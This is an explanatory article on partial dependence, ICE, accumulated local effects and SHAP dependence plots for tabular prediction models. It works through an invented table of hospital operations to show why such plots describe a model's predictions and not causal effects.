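# Feature-dependence plots for tabular models, and the danger of reading them as causal

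## What is a feature-dependence plot, and what can one ask of it?

A feature-dependence plot shows how a prediction model's output varies with one of its inputs. The horizontal axis shows the input's values, and the vertical axis shows either the model's average prediction or the share of each prediction that some method credits to that input. Analysts draw these plots because many models are too large to read directly. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced one of the most popular types, the partial dependence plot, in a 2001 paper. That paper has more than 26,000 citations, according to *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations* by Loftus, Bynum and colleagues.

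Suppose a hospital's planners train a model to predict how long operations will last, and the plot for start time shows higher predictions for operations that begin early in the morning. The plot describes the model's predictions, so moving an operation to the afternoon would not necessarily shorten it. The predictions may only reflect the hospital's habit of scheduling long operations first.

### Tabular models and their predictions

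A tabular model predicts an outcome from a table with one row per case and one column per feature. A feature is a single input, such as a patient's age or the start time of a procedure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a table of 147,000 hospital procedures with 2,185 features, including diagnosis codes, procedure types and location. The outcome was the time the patient spent in the room. Training fits a rule to rows with known outcomes, and the trained model then uses the features of a new row to make a prediction, here a number of minutes. Statisticians write the outcome as y and the prediction as ŷ ("y-hat"). A dependence plot normally shows ŷ, which is easy to confuse with y in conversation.

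A contribution is the part of one prediction that a method attributes to one feature, in the units of the model's output. Suppose the average prediction is 120 minutes and the model predicts 170 for a particular operation. A method might divide the 50 extra minutes into 35 for the type of procedure, 20 for the patient's weight and −5 for the start time. Other methods would divide them differently, so a contribution depends on the method as well as the model. SHAP values are one such division, based on a formula from game theory.

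For many years the default model for tables was a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of if/else rules, such as whether an operation is complex, to arrive at a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence. At each step, as *Finding structure in data using multivariate tree boosting* (2015) describes, the program fits a tree to the remaining errors, scales down the tree's predictions by a fixed step size, and subtracts them from the errors. The final prediction is the starting guess plus the scaled outputs of all the trees. In a hospital where half the operations are simple and last 60 minutes, and half are complex and last 180, the starting guess is the average, 120, which is wrong by 60 minutes every time. A tree that splits the operations by complexity captures those errors, and with a step size of 0.1 it moves the predictions to 114 and 126. The next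 tree works on errors of 54 minutes, and after fifty trees the error is less than half a minute. Later trees tend to make smaller corrections, which *LoBoost* (2026) describes as coarse-to-fine. A realistic model has too many rules for anyone to read one by one. The model that Lundberg and colleagues trained to predict mortality had 6,765 trees.

Tree-based models no longer consistently outperform standard neural networks on tables, although the same authors wrote in 2019 that they did. Their main rivals now are pre-trained tabular networks such as TabPFN, made by the company Prior Labs. The company trains the network in advance on artificial tables. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the network then takes in a user's training rows together with the new rows and returns its predictions in a single pass. It does not adjust its parameters to the user's table.

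*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, June 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that boosted trees were still strong contenders, though pre-trained networks did better on smaller tables. A year later, *Beyond IID* (2026) widened the comparison to 142 datasets. Pre-trained networks matched or beat everything else on tables of up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned trees and conventional neural networks stayed ahead on larger tables and on "grouped" tasks, where the model must predict for a group absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claimed first place overall on both benchmarks for the company's model, but reported that tuned conventional networks scored highest on grouped, large and time-ordered data. Prior Labs was evaluating its own product, and it also employs several of the people behind *Beyond IID*.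 *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) also favours pre-trained networks over trees, with TabPFN-3 beating CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

Many dependence plots need only a model that accepts inputs and returns outputs, so an analyst can draw the same plots for either family. Prior Labs generates TabPFN's artificial training tables from random systems of cause and effect, but the network learns from them to predict one column from the others, so this training does not give its plots a causal meaning.

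### What the axes show

The horizontal axis shows the possible values of one feature in its own units, such as years for age or hours for start time. If the feature has only two values, such as early and late, a pair of bars works as well as a curve.

The vertical axis of a partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction, so a height of 130 means 130 minutes. In a plot of contributions, it shows minutes above or below a baseline, so a height of 10 means that the method attributes ten extra minutes to the feature. A contribution plot may have one dot per case instead of a single curve. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for systolic blood pressure in their mortality model, with a dot for each person in the study. The dots rise with blood pressure but also spread vertically. Among the many people with a recorded pressure of 180, the contribution of that reading to predicted risk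 differed with age. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another.

To draw a plot for one feature, the analyst has to decide what happens to the others. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, call this the fundamental problem of explanations that deal with one variable at a time. Most methods hold the other features at their values in some dataset. That may be unrealistic when changing one feature would change others, and sometimes it makes no sense. Their example is a table with columns for population, GDP and GDP per capita, where nobody can change one column while keeping the other two fixed. A surgical table with columns for planned start, planned finish and planned length has the same problem.

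### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about dependence plots comes from running together three questions that have different answers. It helps to give them names.

The model question is how the model's prediction changes when one input changes. The answer for a single row is the difference between the model's predictions before and after changing one number in that row and leaving the rest alone. Anyone with access to the model can find this answer without knowing anything about surgery, and it is correct even when the model is bad. This is the natural question for someone looking for faults in a model.

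The data question is how the feature and the outcome vary together in the data. One can answer it without a model and without changing anything, by sorting past operations by start time and comparing their average durations. In symbols, the difference is E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y | S = 0], where Y is the duration, S = 1 marks an early start, S = 0 marks a late one, and E[ ] is an average over the cases that fit the condition. A model that predicts well will give about the same answer if one averages its predictions separately over the operations that actually started early and those that actually started late.

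The causal question is what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the feature. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, researchers write this effect as E[Y | do(S = 1)] − E[Y | do(S = 0)], where "do" marks the action. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* distinguishes between changes that spread from an action and inferences that spread from an observation. A nurse who learns that an operation is scheduled for eight o'clock may reasonably infer that it will be long, but moving a short operation to eight o'clock does not make it long.

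The model question and the causal question can have opposite answers. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen simulated a world in which higher parental income raises school funding, and higher funding raises graduates' starting salaries, but higher income lowers salaries if funding stays the same. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict salary from income and funding. With funding held fixed, the forest's predictions rose with income, even though salaries in the simulated world fell.

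People who design methods for computing contributions have long disagreed about whether to address the model question or the data question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum hold that a method should set the input regardless of the other features, since otherwise it presents association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that such a method runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and can assign implausibly large contributions to closely related features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, which seems right, since the two camps are answering different questions.

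Methods that set the input regardless of the other features are called "interventional", which misleadingly suggests that they answer the causal question. They change only the model's input, and drawing causal conclusions about the world from the result requires further assumptions. These can sometimes be met. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for partial dependence is identical to a standard formula for estimating causal effects, and they set out what else must hold to interpret partial dependence causally.

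### Why the answers come apart

A confounder is something that influences both the feature and the outcome. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives the medical example of age, which affects both the treatment doctors choose and how well the patient does afterwards. A plain comparison of patients on different treatments therefore mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of age.

A proxy is a feature that predicts the outcome because it carries information about something else. If a hospital does its heart surgery in one particular room, for example, the room number will help to predict a long stay, although the room itself doesn't lengthen the stay. The surgical data of Lundberg and colleagues included a feature for whether a procedure took place in room 6. To imitate a software fault, they swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 from a certain date onwards, which changed the model's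 inputs even though no operation had moved. A chart of how much the room 6 feature added to the model's error showed clearly when the swap began.

An intervention sets a feature to a value in the world, replacing whatever would normally have determined it. The standard example, which *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* also gives, is random assignment in a clinical trial. Chance alone decides who receives the treatment, so the assignment cannot depend on age or anything else about the patient. Observing a value is different because the feature's usual causes still determine it. For example, when a doctor chooses the treatment, the reasons can include the patient's age.

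A causal effect is how much the outcome would change if we intervened on the feature. If a certain knee replacement would take 95 minutes at eight o'clock and 90 minutes at one, the effect of starting at eight instead of one is five extra minutes. The hospital does the operation only once, so it sees only one of those durations. It has to estimate effects by comparing groups of operations, and the comparison is fair only if the groups do not differ in other ways that affect duration.

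### One hundred invented operations

With real data, nobody knows the true effect of a start time for certain, so it is hard to tell whether a plot has misled anyone. An invented table of 100 operations avoids this problem. In it, S is 1 for an early start and 0 for a late one, and C is 1 for a complex operation and 0 for a simple one.

| Start | Kind | S | C | Number of operations | True duration (minutes) |
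|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Complex | 1 | 1 | 40 | 180 |
| Early | Simple | 1 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Late | Complex | 0 | 1 | 10 | 180 |
| Late | Simple | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The true rule is

duration = 60 + 120C minutes.

The rule does not include S. Durations in a real hospital would scatter around any such rule, but here they follow it exactly, so every discrepancy comes from the method, not from chance.

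The causal effect of time of day on an operation's length is zero, because a complex operation takes 180 minutes at either time and a simple one takes 60.

The data question has a very different answer, because early operations last 72 minutes longer on average than late ones. The 50 early operations average (40 × 180 + 10 × 60) / 50 = 156 minutes, and the 50 late ones average 84. The whole gap comes from complexity, which is the confounder because complex operations tend to start early and also take longer. Start time is a proxy for complexity, since 80 per cent of the early operations are complex, against 20 per cent of the late ones.

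We can't answer the model question from the table alone, because nobody has trained a model on it yet. A model trained on both columns could reproduce every duration from complexity without using the start time, but a model trained without the complexity column could use only the start time.

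## How do partial dependence, individual curves and accumulated effects work?

A plot needs a model, and for the 100 invented operations we can use one short enough to check by hand:

f = 60 + 30S + 60C + 60SC minutes.

Here f is the predicted duration, and S and C mark early starts and complex operations as before. The last term is an interaction that adds an hour only when an operation is both early and complex. The model predicts 60 minutes for a late simple operation, 90 for an early simple one, 120 for a late complex one and 210 for an early complex one.

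This is a bad model of the hospital, since it is right only about late simple operations. Its errors make it a useful example, because a plot used to answer the model question should reproduce f, including its mistakes.

### Partial dependence plots

*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) set out a general method for boosting and proposed the partial dependence plot (PDP) to inspect the resulting models. The graph of the prediction against one feature can differ from row to row, depending on the other features, so the PDP shows the average of all these graphs.

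Let x be a value of the feature under study, let R stand for all the other features, and let f(x, R) be the prediction. The partial dependence function is

PD(x) = E[f(x, R)],

where the average runs over R as it occurs in the whole population, regardless of which x each case really had. With a table of n rows, the estimate is

PD(x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, rᵢ),

where rᵢ holds the other columns of row i. The calculation goes like this:

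1. Pick a grid of values for the feature.
2. Write the first value into the feature's column in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered rows and average its predictions. The average is the height of the plot at that value.
4. Do the same for every other value on the grid, and join the points.

The grid for start time has only two values. With S = 1 in all 100 rows, the model predicts 210 minutes for the 50 complex operations and 90 for the 50 simple ones, so the average is 150. With S = 0 in all rows, it predicts 120 and 60, so the average is 90. The PDP therefore rises from 90 to 150 minutes.

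An alternative is to skip the rewriting and average the predictions separately for the operations that really started early and those that really started late. The early average is (40 × 210 + 10 × 90) / 50 = 186 minutes and the late average is (10 × 120 + 40 × 60) / 50 = 72. The gap of 114 minutes is almost twice the PDP's 60, because most early operations are complex and most late ones are simple. Friedman considered this kind of average and warned that it also picks up associations between the features. The PDP uses the same half-and-half mix of complex and simple cases at both start times.

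Friedman showed that the PDP completely describes how the model uses a feature when the prediction is a sum, g(x) + h(R), or a product, g(x) × h(R), because the other features then only shift or stretch the graph. The example model is neither, because an early start adds 30 minutes to a simple operation and 90 to a complex one, which multiplies the predictions by 1.5 and 1.75 respectively.

When Friedman modelled income using 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, boosted trees with a single split each predicted it about as well as larger trees did. A model built from single-split trees is a sum of one-feature functions, so its PDPs describe it fully. The PDP for age rises to a peak at 45–54 and then falls. Single-split trees were clearly worse than larger trees at predicting the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. With larger trees, the prediction hardly depended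 on gallium when zirconium was low, or on zirconium when gallium was low. Friedman showed this by varying both features at once and plotting the average prediction as a surface.

The basic calculation needs n predictions for every value on the grid. For decision trees, Friedman gave a shortcut that needs only the tree. It starts at the top with the chosen value of x and a weight of 1. At a split on the feature under study, it follows the branch that fits x. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and divides the weight in proportion to the training rows that went each way. The height of the plot at x is the weighted average of the predictions at the ends of the branches.

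When features are correlated, the shortcut can give a different result from the formula. Suppose a tree reproduces f by splitting first on start time and then on complexity. For an early start, the shortcut follows the early branch, where 80 per cent of the training rows are complex, and gives 0.8 × 210 + 0.2 × 90 = 186 minutes. For a late start, it gives 72. These are the plain averages again. A tree that splits on complexity first makes the same predictions, but the shortcut then gives the correct 150 and 90.

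### Individual conditional expectation curves

The PDP's rise of 60 minutes is not true of any of the 100 operations. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each case, which they called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The curve for row i is

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, rᵢ).

An ICE plot has one curve for each of the n rows. Each curve shows how the prediction changes as the feature moves through the grid and the row's other columns stay fixed. The PDP is the average of these curves at each x, so computing a PDP already produces every number that an ICE plot needs. Friedman had suggested a similar check, which was to compute a few of these curves for randomly selected rows and compare them with the average.

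With only two kinds of operation in the table, the 100 curves fall on two lines.

| | Late start | Early start | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve, simple operation | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| ICE curve, complex operation | 120 | 210 | 90 |
| PDP | 90 | 150 | 60 |
| Plain average by actual start | 72 | 186 | 114 |

The two lines are not parallel, which indicates an interaction. In a model without interactions involving the feature, every curve has the same shape and only the heights differ. The PDP cannot show whether there is an interaction, because a model without one, 60 + 60S + 60C, also has a PDP that rises from 90 to 150.

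The average can be flat when effects run in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with one feature when another was positive, and fell equally steeply when the other was negative. The feature seemed hardly to matter in the PDP for boosted trees trained on this data, but the ICE plot showed one group of rising lines and another of falling ones.

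They found a similar pattern in a model of 156 patients from a depression trial, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PDP for treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient from one treatment to the other changed the predicted symptom score by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost a fifth of the observed range. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

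A flexible model can fit an interaction to noise, so Goldstein and colleagues added a visual test. They fitted a model in which treatment had the same effect on everyone, generated artificial outcomes from it by adding reshuffled errors, and retrained the original kind of model on each artificial dataset. This gave them 19 plots made from data with no interaction, and they hid the real plot among them. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The real plot for the depression trial stood out clearly, which is evidence that the effect of treatment varies between patients, although the test does not show that marital status is the reason. For a model of white wine ratings, the evidence of an interaction with acidity was much weaker.

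The slopes of the curves are hard to compare if the curves start at very different heights. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its value at a chosen starting point, so in the hospital example all the curves start at 0 and end at 30 or 90. A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve.

Goldstein and colleagues also recommend marking each curve with a dot at the feature's real value for that case. The rest of the curve consists of predictions for altered rows, which may not resemble any real case. In the wine data, for example, the predicted rating of some low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then began to rise. The rising part had no dots, so no wine in the data supported it.

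### Extrapolation under correlated features

When features are correlated, changing one column while keeping the others fixed can produce combinations that hardly ever occur. The hospital table has ten late complex operations and ten early simple ones, so every combination appears in the data. If the hospital instead did all its complex operations early and all its simple ones late, a model could predict 500 minutes for a late complex operation without making any errors on the hospital's records. The PDP would use that prediction for half of its rows, so its height for a late start would be (50 × 500 + 50 × 60) / 100 = 280 minutes.

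Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, demonstrated the problem with two nearly equal features, x₁ and x₂. They trained a decision tree with 100 end points on 200 data points whose outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂². The PDP for x₁ was much too high at low values, because the calculation combined low x₁ with high x₂. The data had no such combinations, and the tree's predictions for them were far too large.

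They then added noise to the outcome, switched to a neural network, and repeated the exercise 50 times with new data. In cross-validation, which tests a model on rows left out of its training, the networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 per cent of the variation in the outcome, compared with a theoretical figure of 97.2 per cent. Even so, many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. A good test score doesn't rule out an inaccurate PDP here, because the test points lie along the same diagonal as the training points.

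The severity of the distortion depends on the model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues that tree ensembles should be less affected than neural networks, because a tree can only return values learned from real rows, while a smooth function may rise or fall sharply away from the data. The paper does not test this explanation directly. Apley and Zhu's decision tree shows that the limit on a tree's predictions keeps the curve within a plausible range but does not give it the right shape.

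*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods for simulation models, states that PDPs and ICE curves assume independent features. This is a sensible assumption to check for flexible models, but the formula does not strictly require it. If a model follows a simple rule everywhere, including where it has no data, its PDP can be correct even when the features are almost identical.

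### Accumulated local effects

One way to avoid unrealistic combinations is to average the predictions only over cases that really have the feature value in question. Apley and Zhu call the result an M plot, for "marginal". It is the plain average from the hospital example, so it mixes the effect of start time with that of complexity. Their own method, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, also uses only nearby cases, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The steps are as follows:

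1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, set the feature to the interval's upper end and run the model, then set it to the lower end and run the model again. Keep the row's other columns as they are, and take the difference between the two predictions.
3. Average these differences over the rows in the interval. This is the local effect.
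4. Add up the local effects from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Write zₖ₋₁ and zₖ for the ends of interval k and nₖ for the number of rows in it. Before the final subtraction, the height at x is

g(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)],

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing x and the inner sum runs over the rows in interval k. If the model is smooth, narrower and narrower intervals lead to an integral of the average slope:

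g(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x | X = z] dz,

taken from the bottom of the range up to x. The condition X = z means that the slope at each value comes from cases that actually have that value.

A small example shows how the three kinds of average differ. Suppose a model predicts f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are uniform between 0 and 1 and almost equal. They might be a surgeon's estimate of an operation's length and the length of the room booking, both rescaled. Raising x₁ alone raises the prediction by the same amount, so the correct slope for x₁ is 1.

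The M plot has a slope of 2. Cases with x₁ near 0.2 also have x₂ near 0.2, so their average prediction is 0.4, while cases with x₁ near 0.8 have an average prediction of 1.6. The prediction rises by 1.2 as x₁ rises by 0.6, because x₂ rises at the same time.

At each value of x₁, the PDP averages the model's predictions over every x₂ in the table. The mean of x₂ is 0.5, so the PDP's height is x₁ + 0.5 and its slope is 1. But the calculation has to run the model at points such as (0, 1), which are far from the data.

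The ALE plot also has a slope of 1. With ten equal intervals, a case at x₁ = 0.43 and x₂ = 0.44 falls in the interval from 0.4 to 0.5. The predictions at the interval's upper and lower edges are 0.5 + 0.44 = 0.94 and 0.4 + 0.44 = 0.84, and subtracting them cancels x₂. Each interval adds 0.1, so the finished curve runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The calculation never changes x₁ by more than the width of an interval, so it never evaluates the model near (0, 1).

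The PDP is right in this example only because we wrote down a formula that holds everywhere. A trained model could predict almost anything at (0, 1). The ALE curves were close to the true ones for all 50 of Apley and Zhu's neural networks.

Apley and Zhu also tried both methods on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using a neural network with 11 features. One feature was the "feeling temperature", which accounts for humidity and wind. In the PDP, predicted rentals keep rising even above 40°C, while the ALE curve for the same network peaks at about 26°C and then falls. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. This is weaker evidence than their simulations, where they knew the right answer, but the way a PDP is calculated makes their judgment plausible. To find the PDP's height at 40°C, the calculation sets the feeling temperature to 40 in every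 row, including rows for January nights where the thermometer column still shows a temperature near freezing.

ALE also takes less computation than a PDP. It needs two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP needs one per row for every value on the grid. With a grid of 50 values per feature, a PDP needs 25 times as many predictions for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair. When Apley and Zhu plotted pairs of features from the bicycle data on a laptop, each ALE plot took less than a second and each PDP took about eight minutes.

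### What ALE gives up

A PDP shows the predicted number of minutes, but an ALE curve shows only differences from the average, because the last step in computing it centres the curve on zero. ALE's other drawbacks are harder to avoid, but this one is easy to fix by adding the model's average prediction back, as Apley and Zhu did for the bicycle plots.

Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the path that one case would follow if its feature moved across the whole range. In an ALE plot of patient weight, the stretch from 50 to 60 kg comes from patients who weigh about that much, and the stretch from 110 to 120 kg comes from different patients, who are probably taller and may have other illnesses. Each stretch describes a small change for the people in it. Joining the stretches makes the pattern easier to see, but does not provide evidence about a 50 kg patient who comes to weigh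 120 kg with nothing else different. The same warning applies to PDPs.

When features interact, an ALE curve depends on how they are correlated as well as on the model. Apley and Zhu work through f = x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The PDP for x₁ is flat at zero. The ALE curve is ½ρ(x₁² − 1), a parabola that opens upward if ρ is positive and downward if it is negative. This is because the slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and if ρ is positive, cases with high x₁ tend to have high x₂ and therefore positive slopes. Apley and Zhu consider the question of which curve is better largely academic, because with an interaction this strong one should look at both features together.

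The hospital model has the same ambiguity. For a feature with two values, *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) gives a version of ALE that averages the change over the cases at the lower value, which here are the late operations. Of these 50 operations, 10 are complex, with a change of 90 minutes, and 40 are simple, with a change of 30, so the effect of an early start is 42 minutes. Averaging over the early operations instead gives 78. The PDP averages over all 100 operations and gives 60. All three numbers are correct for the same model, but they are averages over different groups of patients.

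Like PDPs, ALE plots are averages, so they also conceal interactions. Apley and Zhu's remedy is an ALE plot of two features at once. In the bicycle data, this plot showed that bad weather reduced rentals most at rush hour. The interaction between weather and hour covered a range of about 110 rentals, almost as much as the effect of weather alone. But when the two features are correlated, some cells of the plot's grid contain no cases, and the software has to fill them with values from nearby cells.

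ALE also has difficulty with unordered categories, because it adds up changes between neighbouring values, and departments such as cardiology, dermatology and orthopaedics have no natural neighbours. In alphabetical order, ALE would relabel heart patients as skin patients and run the model on them, creating the kind of unrealistic combination it is supposed to avoid. Apley and Zhu's software measures how much the other features differ between each pair of categories, then orders the categories so that similar ones are close together. This reduces the problem, but a different order can still give a different curve if the model has interactions. The order doesn't affect a PDP, which shows one bar per category.

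Finally, the analyst must choose the number of intervals. Very narrow intervals contain few cases, which makes the local effects noisy, while wide ones blur the curve and move cases further from their real values. Apley and Zhu used 100 intervals for the bicycle data, with about 174 cases in each.

### Additive models, where the curve is part of the model

All these methods summarise a model after training. An alternative is to train a model that consists of curves in the first place. A generalized additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1986, has the form

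f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

usually with a constant added. Each fⱼ is a shape function, and its graph shows exactly what feature j adds to the prediction. To predict a new case, one reads off the height of each curve and adds the heights together. There is no averaging over other cases, so nothing can disappear in an average. A PDP or an ALE plot of such a model simply returns the same curves, shifted up or down. The explainable boosting machine, which *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) examines, learns these shape functions by boosting.

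A purely additive model gets this clarity by leaving out interactions. Fitting one by least squares to the example model's predictions for the 100 operations gives 54 + 60S + 90C. An early start adds 60 minutes to every operation in this model, whereas in the original it adds 30 to simple operations and 90 to complex ones. The additive model's predictions are 6 minutes too low for late simple and early complex operations and 24 minutes too high for the other two kinds. Its start-time curve exactly describes the effect of start time in the additive model, which only approximates f.

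Correlation is still a problem, in a different form. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, then x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ give almost the same predictions on every real case. The curve for x₁ has a slope of 1, 2 or 0, depending on which of the three models training happens to produce. An analyst can read the curve correctly and still learn little about which feature matters outside the model. PDPs and ALE plots have the same limitation, since both would show a slope of 2 for the model 2x₁.

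### Uncertainty bands

A curve without an uncertainty band doesn't show how much it would change with new data or another equally good model. Several recent papers propose ways to draw these bands, though the bands measure different things.

For additive models, *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* derives a confidence interval for each feature's curve from the mathematics of the boosting procedure. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the rows and retrains the model many times. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) provides intervals for a boosted model's whole prediction. It also gives a "reproduction" interval for the prediction of a second model trained on a fresh dataset. That interval is wider by a factor of √2, about 41 per cent, because both models vary and their variances add.

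Many bands are pointwise, meaning that a 95 per cent band has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true height at any one value of the feature. The chance that it contains the whole curve is lower. If the errors at 20 values were independent, the chance of containing the true height at all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. This matters for conclusions about a curve's shape, such as whether it has a peak. *Simultaneous inference for additive regression* (2026) constructs wider bands meant to cover an entire curve at once. It tests them in simulations with a sine curve and a cosine curve, counting how often the 95 per cent bands contained the true curve at various sample sizes and noise levels. The bands spanned the range from 0.1 to 0.9, leaving out the ends.

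*Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025) uses Bayesian additive regression trees, which produce many plausible versions of the model instead of one, and uses their spread to put credible bands around its PDPs. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) addresses the choice between models. It collects all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, averages their PDPs, and resamples the collection to get a pointwise interval. If two features are nearly identical, some of these models may well rely on one and some on the other, and a band around the best model's curve alone would not reflect that.

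Practitioners also disagree about which rows to use for the curve itself. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) points out that standard software and reference works often use the training rows without giving a reason. Some practitioners defend this because there are more training rows, which makes the average steadier. Others prefer rows the model has not seen, in case it has overfitted. The paper compares training rows, held-out rows and cross-validation for both PDPs and ALE plots. It splits the error of each estimate into bias, a systematic departure from the true curve, and variance, the scatter from one sample to the next. A band that covers only the variance can be narrow even when the curve is biased.

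## How is a SHAP dependence plot made, and what do its dots mean?

A SHAP dependence plot for start time has one dot for each operation. The dot's horizontal position is the operation's start time, and its height is the number of minutes that the start time contributes to the prediction. An ICE plot also treats cases one at a time, but it changes the start time and shows the resulting predictions. A SHAP plot keeps each operation's real start time and divides its prediction among the features, so the meaning of the dots depends on the rule for dividing the prediction.

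### Shapley values

The rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how a group of players should share what they earn together. If the players join the group one at a time, the amount each adds to the group's earnings can depend on who has already joined. Shapley's solution therefore gives each player the average of the amounts they add over every possible order of joining.

For a prediction model, the features are the players, and they share the difference between one case's prediction and the average prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named the resulting contributions SHAP values, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", in 2017. A feature joins when its value becomes known. Let v(A) be the prediction one would expect for a case after learning only the features in the set A. If A is empty, v(A) is the average prediction, and if A contains every feature, it is the model's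 actual prediction f(x). The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders R, and B is the set of features that come before i in that order.

In every order, the steps lead from the average prediction to f(x). The SHAP values therefore add up exactly:

f(x) = v(∅) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M.

Lundberg and colleagues call this property local accuracy, and they list two others, consistency and missingness. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, the feature's contribution does not fall. Missingness means that a feature that never changes v gets a contribution of zero. Shapley's formula is the only one with all three properties, which is the usual argument for preferring SHAP values to other ways of dividing a prediction. But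 the proof assumes v has already been defined, and the expected prediction when some features are unknown can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

### The hundred operations again

The simplest definition fills in the unknown features from the whole table, as a PDP does. In the example model, f = 60 + 30S + 60C + 60SC, the average prediction is

(40 × 210 + 10 × 90 + 10 × 120 + 40 × 60) / 100 = 129 minutes.

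For an early complex operation, the model predicts 210 minutes, so the two features have 81 minutes to share. The calculation needs four expected predictions:

- With nothing known, it is 129.
- With only the early start known, it is (50 × 210 + 50 × 90) / 100 = 150, because half the operations in the table are complex.
- With only the complexity known, it is (50 × 210 + 50 × 120) / 100 = 165, because half the operations start early.
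- With both known, it is 210.

Start time and complexity can be added in either order. If start time comes first, it raises the expected prediction by 21 minutes, from 129 to 150. If it comes second, it raises the expected prediction by 45 minutes, from 165 to 210. Its SHAP value is the average, (21 + 45) / 2 = 33. The same calculation for complexity gives (36 + 60) / 2 = 48. Adding both SHAP values to the starting value of 129 gives the final prediction, 129 + 33 + 48 = 210.

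| Operation | Number | Prediction | SHAP value of start time | SHAP value of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early complex | 40 | 210 | 33 | 48 |
| Early simple | 10 | 90 | 18 | −57 |
| Late complex | 10 | 120 | −42 | 33 |
| Late simple | 40 | 60 | −27 | −42 |

The 100 dots for start time therefore fall on four points, at heights 33 and 18 for early operations and −27 and −42 for late ones. The vertical gap between operations with the same start time comes from the interaction. When the start time comes first, an early start adds 21 minutes to either kind of operation. When it comes second, an early start adds 45 minutes to a complex operation and 15 to a simple one. A model without the interaction, 60 + 60S + 60C, would put every early operation at 30 and every late one at −30.

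A dot's height also depends on the reference rows, which fill in the unknown features. If the analyst used only the 50 late operations as reference rows, the start time of an early complex operation would contribute 66 minutes instead of 33, and the start time of every late operation would contribute nothing. A negative SHAP value means that the feature lowers the prediction relative to the reference rows, not that a late start saves 42 minutes.

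### What TreeExplainer made possible

With two features there are four sets, and each new feature doubles the number. The mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues studied has 79 features, which makes about 6 × 10²³ sets. General-purpose programs therefore sample only some of the sets, so their answers vary from one run to the next. A dependence plot needs a SHAP value for every row in the table, and computing them all by sampling can be very slow.

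TreeExplainer, which Lundberg and colleagues described in a 2019 preprint and a 2020 journal article, computes exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees. Many sets of known features lead to the same branches of a tree, so the program goes down each tree once and tracks what share of all the sets would reach each branch. It tracks sets of different sizes separately because Shapley's formula gives them different weights. The SHAP values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, so the program can handle the trees one by one.

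The computing time grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree, and D the greatest depth. The mortality model has 6,765 trees with a maximum depth of four, so each has at most 16 end points. That gives about 1.7 million units of work per person, which is easy for a computer. For a smaller model of kidney disease, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose methods would need almost two days of processor time to give accurate answers, or more than three years to also give the interaction values described below.

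An older shortcut for trees, which Lundberg and colleagues attribute to a programmer named Saabas, follows a case down the tree and credits each change in the expected prediction to the feature at that split. It therefore considers the features in only one order, the order of the tree's splits. They show that this shortcut can give a feature less credit after the model is changed to depend on it more.

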